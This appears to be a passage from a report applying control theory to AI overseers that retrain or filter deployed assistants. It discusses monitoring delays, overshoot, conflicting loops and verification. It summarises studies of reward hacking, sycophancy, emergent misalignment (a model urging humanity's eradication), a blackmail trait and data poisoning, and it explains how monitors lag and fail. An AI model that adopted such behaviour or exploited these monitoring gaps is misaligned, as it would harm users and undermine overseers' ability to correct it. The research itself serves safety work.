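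Some sensible-looking habits can make overshooting worse. Developers often train networks with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the next one. Giladi and colleagues found that when updates are delayed, increasing standard momentum requires smaller steps, and they recommend turning it off when delays are long. An overseer that treated several corrections in one direction as a reason to make a larger one would run a similar risk.

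### When the data reacts to the model

The assistant's users often change their behavior in response to the overseer, though we have assumed so far that they don't. If a filter becomes stricter, some attackers give up and others rephrase, so the correction itself changes the next batch of training data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Performative Prediction*. In their setting, a developer trains a model, releases it, collects the data that people produce in response, retrains from that data, and repeats. They proved that the model settles if

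ε < γ/β

The symbol ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that if the model's parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction around its minimum, so a large γ means that the data determine the best parameters precisely. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the data or the parameters change by one unit, so a large β means that a small shift in the data can move the parameters a long way. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the settling point by at most εβ/γ, which the condition keeps below 1.

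A filter with one parameter, its strictness s, can fail to settle. Each week the overseer sets s to match the previous week's average level of attack, using squared error. Strictness discourages attackers, so the level of attack is 10 − 1.2s. The sensitivity of 1.2 is above the limit γ/β, which is 1 for squared error. Strictness would stay constant at about 4.55, but if it starts at 5 it goes to 4, 5.2, 3.76, 5.49 and 3.41, moving further from 4.55 each week. A strict filter makes attacks rare, so the overseer relaxes it, and attacks increase again. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the same procedure would settle.

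In this example, the attackers' reaction multiplies the deviation by −1.2 each week, even though all the evidence arrives on time. A gain of 2.2 would have the same effect in the loop without delay, so an overseer that fits its data perfectly can still have too high a gain.

The theorem offers limited reassurance about language models. It requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't have. Also, the model at the settling point is only the best one for the data that results from using it, and a different model might do better on the data that would result from using that model instead.

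### How long AI monitoring takes

The most concrete public figures on delay concern AI agents that write code inside AI companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) collects them from the companies' own documents. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that an AI monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a 30-minute delay before review. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that automated filters narrowed down what its monitors flagged and that people then reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week.

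Both companies described reviewing sessions after they end. Anthropic's staff often gave its model tasks lasting hours or a whole day, so a monitor might not examine an early mistake until a day after the agent made it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the verdict on code may arrive after coworkers have merged it.

Because d counts rounds of correction, the effect of a thirty-minute delay depends on how often the overseer acts. The delay hardly matters if the overseer edits an assistant's instructions once a day, but if it edits them every ten minutes, its evidence is three rounds old and the largest stable gain drops from 2 to 0.45. Correcting more often does not make the evidence arrive sooner, so an overseer that does so has to make each correction smaller to stay stable. The full delay also includes the time needed to collect enough conversations, choose a change and apply it, which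 for retraining could be much longer than the review.

Anthropic's thirty summaries a week is a review capacity, which can cause a delay when more summaries arrive than reviewers can read. If the filters passed on sixty a week and reviewers took them in order, the backlog would grow by thirty a week, and after two months a new summary would wait about eight weeks. The delay would keep growing, so no fixed gain would be safe in that loop.

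Carlucci and colleagues used methods from aviation and other industries to look for ways such a system could fail even when every part works. In one, a safety team correctly decides to shut down an agent, but the signal or the approval arrives after the harm is done. In another, the company upgrades the model overnight while the monitors remain calibrated to the old one. If the overseer has write access, that upgrade could also change the gain, because the new model may respond differently to the same correction. The analysis describes a generic company pieced together from public documents, so these are possible failures to look for, not observed ones.

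Delay is less of a problem when an overseer blocks actions than when it makes corrections, because a screen like the one on Anthropic's main internal platform checks each action before it takes effect.

### Swings in deployed models

The best-known overshoot in a deployed model involved flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it praise users excessively and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals keeping flattery in check. OpenAI trained GPT-5, launched that August, to flatter less. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and about a week later OpenAI announced it was making the model warmer.

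OpenAI's staff, not an AI overseer, chose the rewards, read the complaints and decided what to change. The case is also a rather loose example of oscillation, because GPT-5 was a different model and some of the people who found it cold were upset at losing the old one. It does show that a company with many skilled staff can push a model's manner too far, and that user complaints may be its first clear measurement of the problem. The withdrawal in April was safe in one respect, because restoring an earlier version returns the model to a known state and so can't overshoot in the way a new correction can.

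The closest evidence on AI-run corrections is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which many of the retrained models overshot by refusing too much. A check rejected those versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have swung back too far in the next round. The reasons to expect sustained oscillation from an AI overseer come from the mathematics and from experience with other software.

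### Remedies and the speed they cost

According to Litoiu and colleagues, control design usually aims for the largest correction that doesn't make the system unstable. An overseer that can't predict its own gain should make much smaller corrections. The table shows the effect of four remedies on the loop with K = 0.8 and one round of delay, again starting from 10.

| Remedy | Furthest past the target | Stays within one point from | What it costs |
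|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.6 | Round 22 | |
| Smaller steps: K = 0.25 | Never passes it | Round 8 | Larger standing error under constant pressure |
| Dead band: ignore errors of up to 3 points | −6 | Never: it rests at −2.16 | Small errors remain |
| Waiting period: skip a round after each correction | Never passes it | Round 5 | New problems may wait an extra round |
| Rate limit: at most 3 points a round | −2.8 | Round 15 | Slow in an emergency |

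Smaller steps are the simplest remedy, but they can leave the assistant permanently too permissive, even though the loop is stable. This doesn't happen when the assistant starts with one error and nothing else disturbs it. But if users keep finding new tricks that push x up by one point every round, the assistant settles where the correction exactly cancels the push, at x = 1/K. That is 1.25 points at K = 0.8, 4 points at K = 0.25 and 10 points at K = 0.1.

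A dead band is a range of errors that the overseer ignores. Thermostats use a related method, hysteresis, in which the heating switches only after the temperature passes the target by a small margin. A dead band is most useful against noise, since an overseer whose measurements are off by three points shouldn't correct a deviation of two. It doesn't prevent oscillation when the gain is too high. At K = 1.2, the assistant still swings to −27 by round 10 with the same dead band.

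Waiting works best in this example. An overseer that waits until it has measured the effect of its last correction effectively has no delay, so the system settles even at K = 1.2. But it is hard to know how long to wait, and an overseer that waits a week for reliable evidence can't respond to a trick that spreads overnight. Requiring human approval for each change also slows the response, and unless the overseer measures again afterwards, it adds delay without the stability that waiting provides.

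A rate limit caps the size of each change. This limits the damage from an unstable loop but doesn't make the loop stable. At K = 1.2 and a limit of three points, the assistant keeps swinging about three points either way indefinitely. With the same limit, an overseer needs at least four rounds to undo a sudden jump of ten points.

An overseer could also react to the trend in the error. In an example from Litoiu and colleagues, a group of servers misses its target by enough to call for four extra machines, but the controller starts only three if the shortfall is already shrinking. This reduces overshoot when the measurements are recent, but a delayed trend can mislead as badly as a delayed error, and noise affects a trend more than a level.

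A controller that corrects too cautiously can fail, as tests of SmartConf show. Wang and colleagues used SmartConf to control a queue of requests in a database that would crash if it ran out of memory. With a controller that corrected only a tenth of the error each time, the queue began to shrink at about 25 seconds, but too slowly, and the database crashed at 80 seconds. SmartConf was equally cautious while memory use was low, but it corrected the whole error at once when use passed a safety line about 10% below the true limit, and the database did not crash. In a separate test, the database handled 36% more writes with SmartConf than with the best fixed setting, which had to be low enough for the heaviest part of the workload. These results support letting software correct itself, if someone has chosen the steps carefully.

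An AI overseer could copy this asymmetry by tightening an assistant's refusals quickly and relaxing them slowly. The comparison is imperfect because a queue that is briefly too short only delays requests, while an assistant that refuses too much can withhold medical information from someone who needs it. A developer who chooses fast tightening and slow relaxation has decided that excessive refusal may last longer than insufficient refusal.

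## Unintended adaptation: wrong triggers, interfering loops and side effects

Even a well-tuned correcting loop can cause an unintended adaptation, in which it responds to the wrong cause or has effects that its designers did not intend. The overseer may act on a false reading, for example by tightening a filter because a faulty grader marked good answers as harmful. Two loops that each work well alone may push the system away from its intended behavior when they run together. A correction may also remove the fault it targets but damage a quality that nobody was measuring.

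Engineers have seen many false readings and conflicting loops in ordinary software and have some tools for finding them. Most evidence on side effects comes from language models, where those tools work less well.

### How Amazon's automation broke its own service

On the night of 19 October 2025, software that Amazon had built to keep its DynamoDB database reachable cut off access to it in northern Virginia. Many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on DynamoDB, so the failure spread, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat and Venmo among the services users could not reach.

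Amazon's cloud division, AWS, later explained the fault in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Other computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service and updates them automatically as machines fail or new ones are added. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the machines and regularly writes a new plan for which addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so the others can continue if one fails.

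Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the current one. That night, one Enactor passed the check and then ran unusually slowly while the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one, because its check was out of date. At the same time, the second Enactor was running a clean-up that deletes plans many generations old, and it deleted the old plan that had just gone live. This emptied DynamoDB's address record and left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand, which took until 2:25 a.m.

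Both Enactors worked as designed, but the slow one relied on a check that was out of date by the time it acted. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with a model. Suppose it confirms that it has the latest version of the assistant, then spends two days retraining it. If another overseer releases a safety fix on the first day and the first overseer doesn't notice, putting the retrained version into service will remove the fix. To prevent this, the overseer would have to check the version again at the moment of release.

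The recovery caused more trouble. When DynamoDB came back, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to re-register a huge number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and every failed attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually cleared the backlog by limiting new work and restarting some machines.

Later that morning, false readings took healthy equipment out of service. Amazon's load balancers spread requests over many servers, and an automatic health check removes any that seem to have failed. The checking system had begun to use new servers before their network settings had reached them, so some checks failed even though the equipment being tested was working. The automation repeatedly withdrew that equipment and put it back when the next check passed. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered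 an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 and switched off the failover at 9:36, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

Amazon disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, which is the same rate limit described in the section on oscillation. It did not give up on automation, which would have been impractical with so many records to maintain.

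### Adaptation graphs

Engineers can find some conflicts between loops before they run the system. *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior* (Abdelzaher, 2008), a set of tutorial slides, describes a way to do this using an adaptation graph. The engineer draws an arrow from one quantity to another if a change in the first causes a change in the second. The arrow gets a plus sign if both move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Some arrows stand for rules that a programmer wrote, and others for natural consequences. If the product of the signs around a closed path is negative, a disturbance comes back reversed and the loop works against it. If the product is positive, the loop reinforces the disturbance.

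Abdelzaher's example is a web server with two policies. One saves energy by lowering the processor's speed when the load is light. The other, admission control, keeps delays short by admitting fewer requests when delays rise.

| Arrow | Reason | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Load → speed | The energy policy slows a lightly loaded processor | + |
| Speed → delay | A slower processor takes longer over each request | − |
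| Delay → requests admitted | Admission control turns requests away when delay rises | − |
| Requests admitted → load | Fewer requests mean less work | + |

The product (+)(−)(−)(+) is positive. A light load makes the processor slow down, so delay rises, the server admits fewer requests and the load becomes lighter still. The server ends up slow and underused while it rejects requests. Each policy is stable on its own. With only admission control, a longer delay leads to fewer admitted requests, a lighter load and then a shorter delay, so the product is negative.

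The sign gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If each trip round a positive loop returns half the disturbance that entered it, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. The loop runs away only if each trip returns more than it started with. A negative product doesn't guarantee stability either, since a loop with too much gain or delay oscillates. Abdelzaher describes a server farm with two energy-saving policies, one that slows processors and one that switches machines off. The combined graph is still negative, but Abdelzaher calls it potentially unstable because both policies act on the same delay.

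In experiments reported in *Integrating Adaptive Components* (Heo, Henriksson and colleagues, 2007), that pair of policies used more energy together, although each was efficient alone. The slower processors probably increased delay, which led the other policy to switch on more machines. The remedy was "co-adaptation", in which one module chooses all the settings to serve a common goal. On a farm of 17 servers, this cut energy use by more than half when the workload was not high.

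### Two overseers on one assistant

An assistant with two overseers can have the same problem if one tightens a filter when harmful answers increase and the other retrains the assistant to comply more readily when needless refusals increase. This creates a positive feedback loop in which more harmful answers lead to a stricter filter, the stricter filter causes more needless refusals, those refusals lead to a more compliant assistant, and the more compliant assistant gives more harmful answers.

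Let h be the number of harmful answers and r the number of needless refusals in a fixed set of tests. Each overseer removes a share K of its own error in each round. Every harmful answer that the filter removes adds q needless refusals, and every needless refusal that the retraining removes adds p harmful answers:

h(t+1) = (1 − K)·h(t) + K·p·r(t)

r(t+1) = (1 − K)·r(t) + K·q·h(t)

One combination of the two errors is multiplied by 1 − K + K·√(pq) each round. If pq is above 1, this factor is above 1 for every positive K, so this combination keeps growing. Smaller corrections, the simplest way to stop oscillation, only slow that growth.

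With p = 1.5, q = 1 and K = 0.25, suppose the system starts with ten harmful answers and no needless refusals. After three rounds, harmful answers have fallen to 6.3, and the overseers seem to be succeeding. Both errors then rise, and by round 13 there are more than ten harmful answers and about eight needless refusals.

A single overseer in charge of both tools would do the opposite. It would retrain the assistant to refuse more, which would remove 30 harmful answers but add 20 needless refusals. It would then relax the filter enough to remove those 20 refusals, which would bring back 20 harmful answers. Both errors would then be at zero. Real side effects are unlikely to stay proportional over such a large change, but the example shows why two competent overseers can both be pushing the wrong way.

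### Managers that ignore one another

*Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs* (Kephart, Chan and colleagues, 2007) describes a conflict of this kind that IBM ran into by accident. The researchers connected two existing IBM products. The performance manager limited how many requests a server handled at once, and the power manager kept the server under a power limit by changing its processor speed. In one test, the researchers held the number of clients constant and fixed the power limit at 100 watts. The system should have settled, but processor speed and use swung widely throughout.

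The performance manager calculated how many cycles each request used as if the processor always ran at 3,000 MHz, when it was usually slower. A request that kept a 2,000 MHz processor busy for 25 milliseconds used 50 million cycles, but the performance manager would count 75 million. Because its estimates were too high, it admitted fewer requests. Power use fell, so the power manager raised the processor's speed. The estimates then dropped, and the performance manager admitted more requests. These swings stopped when the researchers gave the performance manager the true speed. With that information and a well-chosen policy for the power limit, the two products saved about 10% of the power.

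AI overseers could share such information easily if one company runs them all. But a company might buy its filter from one supplier and its model from another, and the suppliers may not want to reveal how their systems work.

*WASL* (Pervaiz, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses that situation in cloud computing. In its example, one module adjusts how many processor cores the search engine Xapian uses, and another adjusts the speed of the machine. Each module meets its target when it runs alone, but together they raised tail latency, the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, by 35%. When searches were fast enough, both modules cut resources to save money and power, and searches became too slow. Then both added resources, and the cycle repeated. Cutting from eight cores to four instead of two, and making similarly smaller cuts to the other settings, could have prevented one of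 these slowdowns.

Pervaiz and colleagues conclude that the modules interfere largely because they adapt at mismatched rates. When several change their settings quickly, none can separate its own effects from the others'. Their program, WASL, adjusts each module's rate of adaptation without requiring the modules to communicate. Each module compares its predicted delay with the measured delay, and if the gap exceeds a threshold, WASL multiplies the module's rate by the threshold divided by the gap. With a threshold of 0.05 and a gap of 0.2, the module adapts at a quarter of its usual rate.

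The researchers report that this cut tail latency by up to 84%, which is an average for one type of controller. The figure probably means that latency was 84% higher without WASL, so the cut was about 46%, still a large improvement for such a simple rule. A true cut of 84% would require latency to be about six times as high without WASL, but the paper reports that it was roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times that of a central controller, which WASL nearly matched.

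An AI overseer could follow the rule too, by making a smaller correction whenever the last one didn't have the predicted effect. However, WASL fails if even one module doesn't use it. Slowing down also can't stabilize the two overseers in the example above, because their loop diverges at any speed.

*Adaptguard* (Heo and Abdelzaher, 2009) presents a blunter remedy for a runaway loop. AdaptGuard monitors a system for signs of approaching instability, identifies the loop responsible and replaces it with cautious fixed settings that don't react to measurements. It needs no model of the software in advance, and in tests with deliberately introduced faults, it could anticipate the instability and find the right loop. With an AI overseer, the equivalent would be to suspend its write access and return the assistant to a conservative earlier version.

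### When one repair worsens another fault

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to related prompts. It is attractive for an automated overseer because nobody has to write the correct answers. The agents in the August 2026 study used this idea to counter deception, training Gemma to give the same answers with and without pressure.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on models deliberately given one fault each. The strongest method, activation consistency training, trains a model until its activations on a prompt with added pressure, such as a user's wrong guess, match those on the plain prompt. Reward hacking fell in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19 points and fell in only two of 20 runs.

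Africa and Mani suggest that the training weakens faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens those that stay the same. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, while their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. The sycophantic models also often gave sycophantic answers to the plain prompts, so the training taught them to copy bad answers. Earlier researchers had found the method helpful on ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually sound.

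In these experiments, cheating and sycophancy were in different models, so no single model was seen to cheat less and become more sycophantic. The rise in sycophancy was strong in base models, which have had only pretraining, but almost zero in models that had already learned to follow instructions, which are the kind an overseer would normally correct.

The same study has a more direct example of a side effect, one that an overseer measuring only reward hacking would have missed. Before consistency training, the models scored almost zero on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models help with harmful requests. Afterwards the average was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. The rise is small, and part of it may come from the models giving more coherent answers in general, which also raises the score.

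Africa and Mani also looked for a way to predict such effects. Some methods sample several answers, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring one. The researchers proved that this selection produces more misaligned answers if misalignment becomes more common as scores rise, and fewer if it becomes less common. An overseer could check this before training. But in most of the experiments, scores and misalignment were almost unrelated, so the check would have predicted little change. Large changes happened anyway. Reward hacking fell by about 20 points even when the method sampled only one answer, with no selection. The researchers think the general style and content of the training answers mattered more than the choice among them.

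### When narrow training has broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model began to argue for the eradication of humanity and to suggest violence as a way to make quick money. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, reward hacking on harmless tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music.

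In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured misalignment more carefully, using 13 datasets and eight models. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions close to the subject of the training. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. An overseer that tracks only one overall score could therefore replace one set of faults with another without noticing.

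For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. An overseer that trains a model on sound examples is therefore unlikely to cause the effect. The danger comes from an overseer that misjudges which examples are sound. A systematic error in a few thousand answers about medicine might affect the model's behavior on many other topics.

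Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. One popular account is that harmful training switches on a general "evil persona", visible as a shared direction in the model's activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends on the training data and is largely predictable. They used the model's activations before harmful training to measure how far 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts. The retrained model generally gave worse answers to prompts that were closer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so a forecast for any single prompt would be less accurate.

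Li and colleagues also tested whether a repair carries over from one misaligned model to another. They took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same model trained instead on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. An overseer that reused a repair because the symptoms looked the same could therefore make the second model worse.

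### Drawing the graph for a set of weights

The web server's graph is easy to draw because programmers wrote two of its arrows and the other two follow from how computers work. Nobody has such a graph for the weights of a language model. A developer could estimate one by training against each fault in turn and testing for all the others. With ten faults, that would take ten corrections and test 90 possible arrows, which is practical for a small model.

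It is less clear how long those arrows would stay accurate. In Africa and Mani's experiments, a correction that made base models more sycophantic had almost no effect on sycophancy in instruction-trained ones. A few exploratory runs also suggested that consistency training, which usually reduces reward hacking in smaller models, can increase it in models with 70 billion weights. Every correction produces a new model, so an overseer's last change could have made its graph out of date.

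The effects of training data don't always add up. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that data with little effect on its own can cause misalignment when mixed with clean data. Removing the suspected cause of a behaviour may also fail to remove the behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining data carry the behaviour.

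Researchers have begun to map parts of the mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their role in misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every misaligned model it covers. This overlap is compatible with the failed transfer that Li and colleagues found, because models could use the same components in different ways. Researchers would still need much more than a list of shared components to build a graph that shows how a given correction will affect honesty or refusals.

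Adaptation graphs are therefore most useful for the filters, complaints, user reactions and other overseers around the model, because people can observe those links and mark each one as positive or negative. Inside the model, an overseer can measure only the side effects it thought to test for, and Li and colleagues' distances suggest testing first on prompts that resemble the training data. AdaptGuard waits for trouble and then disconnects the loop, which requires no graph but does require a measurement that shows the trouble. A web server's delay rises within seconds, but a model can lose an untested quality without any measurement changing.

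## Verifying the adaptation logic

Developers usually test a model before they release it, but once an overseer corrects the model, the test results describe a version that is no longer in use. Engineers of self-adaptive software have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues hold that a system must meet its requirements before, during and after every change, and they separate the requirements on the managed system from those on the process that changes it.

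For an overseer, this means verifying both its procedure for making corrections and each correction it makes. An overseer may follow its procedure perfectly and still pick training examples that make the assistant worse. It may also pick good examples but overwrite someone else's safety fix when it installs the result. Developers can check the procedure before the overseer starts work and again whenever they change it, but they have to check the corrections one at a time, for as long as the overseer keeps making them.

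*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns et al., 2017) combines evidence from before and after deployment in an assurance case, the structured safety argument that industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control already use. Engineers write the part about the controller before deployment, and software adds evidence each time the controller picks a new configuration. One example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and sensors when a sensor slows down or fails. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements every ten metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. If the controller can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, it stops the vehicle.

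An assistant has no equally harmless way to stop. If it refuses everything, the nurse gets no answer about painkillers, and if the overseer restores an earlier version, the old fault returns.

### Waiting for a safe moment

A change can do damage even when the old and new versions both work. *The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) sets out general rules for changing part of a program while the rest keeps running. Its condition for a safe change is quiescence, which means that the component is doing nothing, no unfinished task elsewhere will need it, and no new task that needs it can start.

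Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, show that replacing a component while it is idle can still cause errors. In their example, a web portal gets a security token from an authentication component and passes it to a processing component, which sends it back to the authentication component for checking. The authentication component is idle between issuing the token and checking it. If engineers replace it during that time with a version that uses stronger encryption, the new version will reject the token that the old one issued.

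To reach quiescence, engineers first find every component that might call the one they want to replace. They stop those components from starting new tasks, let the current tasks finish, replace the component, and then allow new tasks again. This is safe but slow, because much of the system has to wait. Baresi and colleagues propose a looser condition, version consistency, under which each task and all the smaller tasks it starts must run entirely on either the old version or the new one.

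They also proved that no program can decide, for every possible update, whether it is safe to make while the component is idle. In the proof, one component calls another twice, first with the number 2 and then with the result of the first call. The old version always returns 0. The new version returns 1 when it receives 2, and 0 when it receives 1, so the second call returns 0 with either version. But if the swap happens between the calls, the new version receives 0, which never happens when it handles both calls, and runs an arbitrary program before returning. The update is safe only if that program stops, and no general method can decide whether a program will stop. Engineers therefore rely on conditions that are stricter than necessary but that software can check.

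An overseer could apply version consistency to an assistant by letting each conversation finish on the version it started with. This matters most for agents that work on one task for hours, since a retrained model might misread a half-finished plan. The company would have to run both versions for a while, which takes extra computing power but is otherwise easy. However, all these methods depend on the old version being correct. An overseer usually replaces a version because it has a fault, and that fault can still affect every conversation that continues on the old version. For an urgent fix, it may be better to interrupt users.

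### Checking the loop before it runs

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Arcaini, Riccobene and Scandurra (2017), in *Formal design and verification of self-adaptive systems with decentralized control*, used one to look for loops that interfere with each other. They modelled a smart home with five loops, including one that closes the window when the heater is on, to save heat, and another that opens it when the air is bad. The checker found that both conditions can hold at once, so the two loops can send the same window opposite commands in the same step. The owner then has to decide whether heat or fresh air matters more.

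This check detects when two loops write different values to the same setting. It would not detect the conflict between the two overseers in the previous section, because one changed a filter and the other retrained the model. To find that conflict, engineers would need an adaptation graph or a model of how the assistant responds to each change.

Arcaini and colleagues also checked that each loop carries out its steps in the right order. The monitoring step must record information before the executing step acts on it. They applied both checks to a traffic system with increasing numbers of cameras. With four cameras, the search for interference tested 10,816 properties and took more than two and a half hours. With five, it had 38,875 properties to test and ran out of time after three hours. The check on the order of steps needed only three more properties for each added camera, and it finished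 in less than 20 minutes with ten cameras. Neither check covers timing or uncertainty, so a loop could pass both and still oscillate.

Even a perfect check covers only a model of the loop, and a programmer may make a mistake when turning that model into code. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) avoids this step by running the verified model itself. Whatever the checker proved about the loop then also holds in operation, provided that the software that runs the model has no bugs. Engineers need to verify that software only once, because they can reuse it for other loops.

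### Checking each correction

A correct loop can still make poor choices, so ActivFORMS tests the available options every time it considers a change. Weyns and Iftikhar tried this on a network of 15 small wireless sensors that monitors university buildings in Leuven. The loop adjusts how the sensors pass messages along, to keep message loss below 10% and use as little energy as possible. Every nine and a half minutes, it chooses among 216 combinations of settings.

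An exhaustive model checker calculates the exact result for each option, but it finished only about eight of the 216 options in the eight minutes available. ActivFORMS uses statistical model checking, which simulates each option many times and estimates the result. With the settings used, the estimate of message loss should be within one percentage point of the model's true value 90% of the time. Testing all the options and making the change took 37 seconds on average.

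| Method | Messages lost | Energy use compared with full power |
|---|---|---|
| Every sensor at full power, no adaptation | 2.6% | 100% |
| Exhaustive checking, stopped after eight minutes | 6.1% | 77% |
| ActivFORMS | 4.9% | 73% |

More precise estimates take longer to compute. When the researchers narrowed the margin from five percentage points to one, the time for one option rose from about 8 milliseconds to 204. This is close to what theory predicts, since an estimate five times as precise needs about 25 times as many simulations. ActivFORMS also does not support requirements about rare events, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to copy it for an AI overseer, because the worst answers an assistant can give are usually rare.

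A correct approval may also be out of date by the time the system acts on it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in five simulated systems, including a version of the Leuven network. They checked actions that a controller had proposed, then checked the same actions again against the state of the system eight steps later. Between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system. Some changes were harmless, because a forbidden action had become acceptable, but between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were right when given had become wrong.

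Shraga and colleagues' remedy gives each approval an expiry time. For example, if the limit on lost messages is 10%, the current loss is 6%, and it has recently been changing by about one point per step, the loss could reach the limit in four steps. An approval that is eight steps old therefore no longer counts, and the system uses a fallback instead. This cut the share of approvals that had gone wrong to between 0% and 1.8%. The expiry time is only an estimate, because a sudden change can push the loss past the limit before the approval expires. Shraga and colleagues also did not test the remedy with a language model as the judge. When they tested four language models as judges on the simulated network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approvals were wrong eight steps later, including some that had been wrong from the start.

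The approval of a patch to an assistant should at least identify the exact version the overseer tested and the version it is meant to replace, so that a later change to either one cancels the approval.

### Evidence that goes out of date

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) argues that nobody can finish verifying a system that keeps changing. It defines perpetual assurances as evidence that people and the system produce together, continuously, from the first design until the system is retired. People must be able to read and audit this evidence, and new evidence must be available before the system starts doing anything the existing evidence doesn't cover.

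They list 15 sources of uncertainty that make this necessary. The most important one for an overseer is model drift. As a system adapts, engineers' description of it stops matching the system, so conclusions drawn from that description may be false. An overseer's record of how the assistant responds to training goes out of date in the same way, because each correction produces a new model.

Weyns and colleagues also require evidence about the tools that produce the evidence. If a model checker verifies the system while it runs, someone has to certify the model checker for that use. This requirement is hard to meet for an AI overseer. A model checker stays the same until its developers release a new version, so a certificate can last for years. The grader that judges an assistant's answers is often another language model, and companies replace these models every few months.

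People can check a grader by labelling some answers themselves. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 harmful answers, they would need about 300 harmful answers, and the grader would have to catch every one. They would have to repeat this with each new grader, and probably after large changes to the assistant too, since a retrained model may be harmful in ways that are new to the grader.

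### When a language model writes the rules

A model checker needs rules to examine, but much of an AI overseer's adaptation logic isn't written down. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) address this by having a language model write the controller as a list of rules. In their main test, an agent has to visit three goals on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle, and each move has a 30% chance of slipping sideways. The rules must bring the agent to each goal with probability at least 0.8.

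The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of meeting a requirement under the worst choices that the rules permit. If the list of rules fails, the language model receives a description of where runs go wrong and which rule was responsible, then writes a new list. In one example, a stored list met a requirement on a new map with a probability of 0.793. The system rejected it, generated another list that reached 0.822, and used that one.

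When Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the rule lists, PRISM verified them on about 90% of grids that weren't used in writing them. It verified the model's first attempts, made without feedback or repair, on only 76% of the random grids and 43% of those with a regular layout. In a version of Pac-Man, none of the lists passed on the long games, and neither did controllers built by other methods. At one of the two lengths, the limit was so tight that only a nearly perfect player could have met it. In every test the system refused to use a list it couldn't verify, so the language model's mistakes caused delays but did not reduce safety.

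Language models can also help write the requirements. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes using them to translate ordinary language into formal rules, while conventional monitoring software guards against their errors. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) surveys several attempts at such translation. However, a checker verifies only the formula it receives. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof doesn't show that the system meets the requirement, so someone who understands both the requirement and the formula has to compare them.

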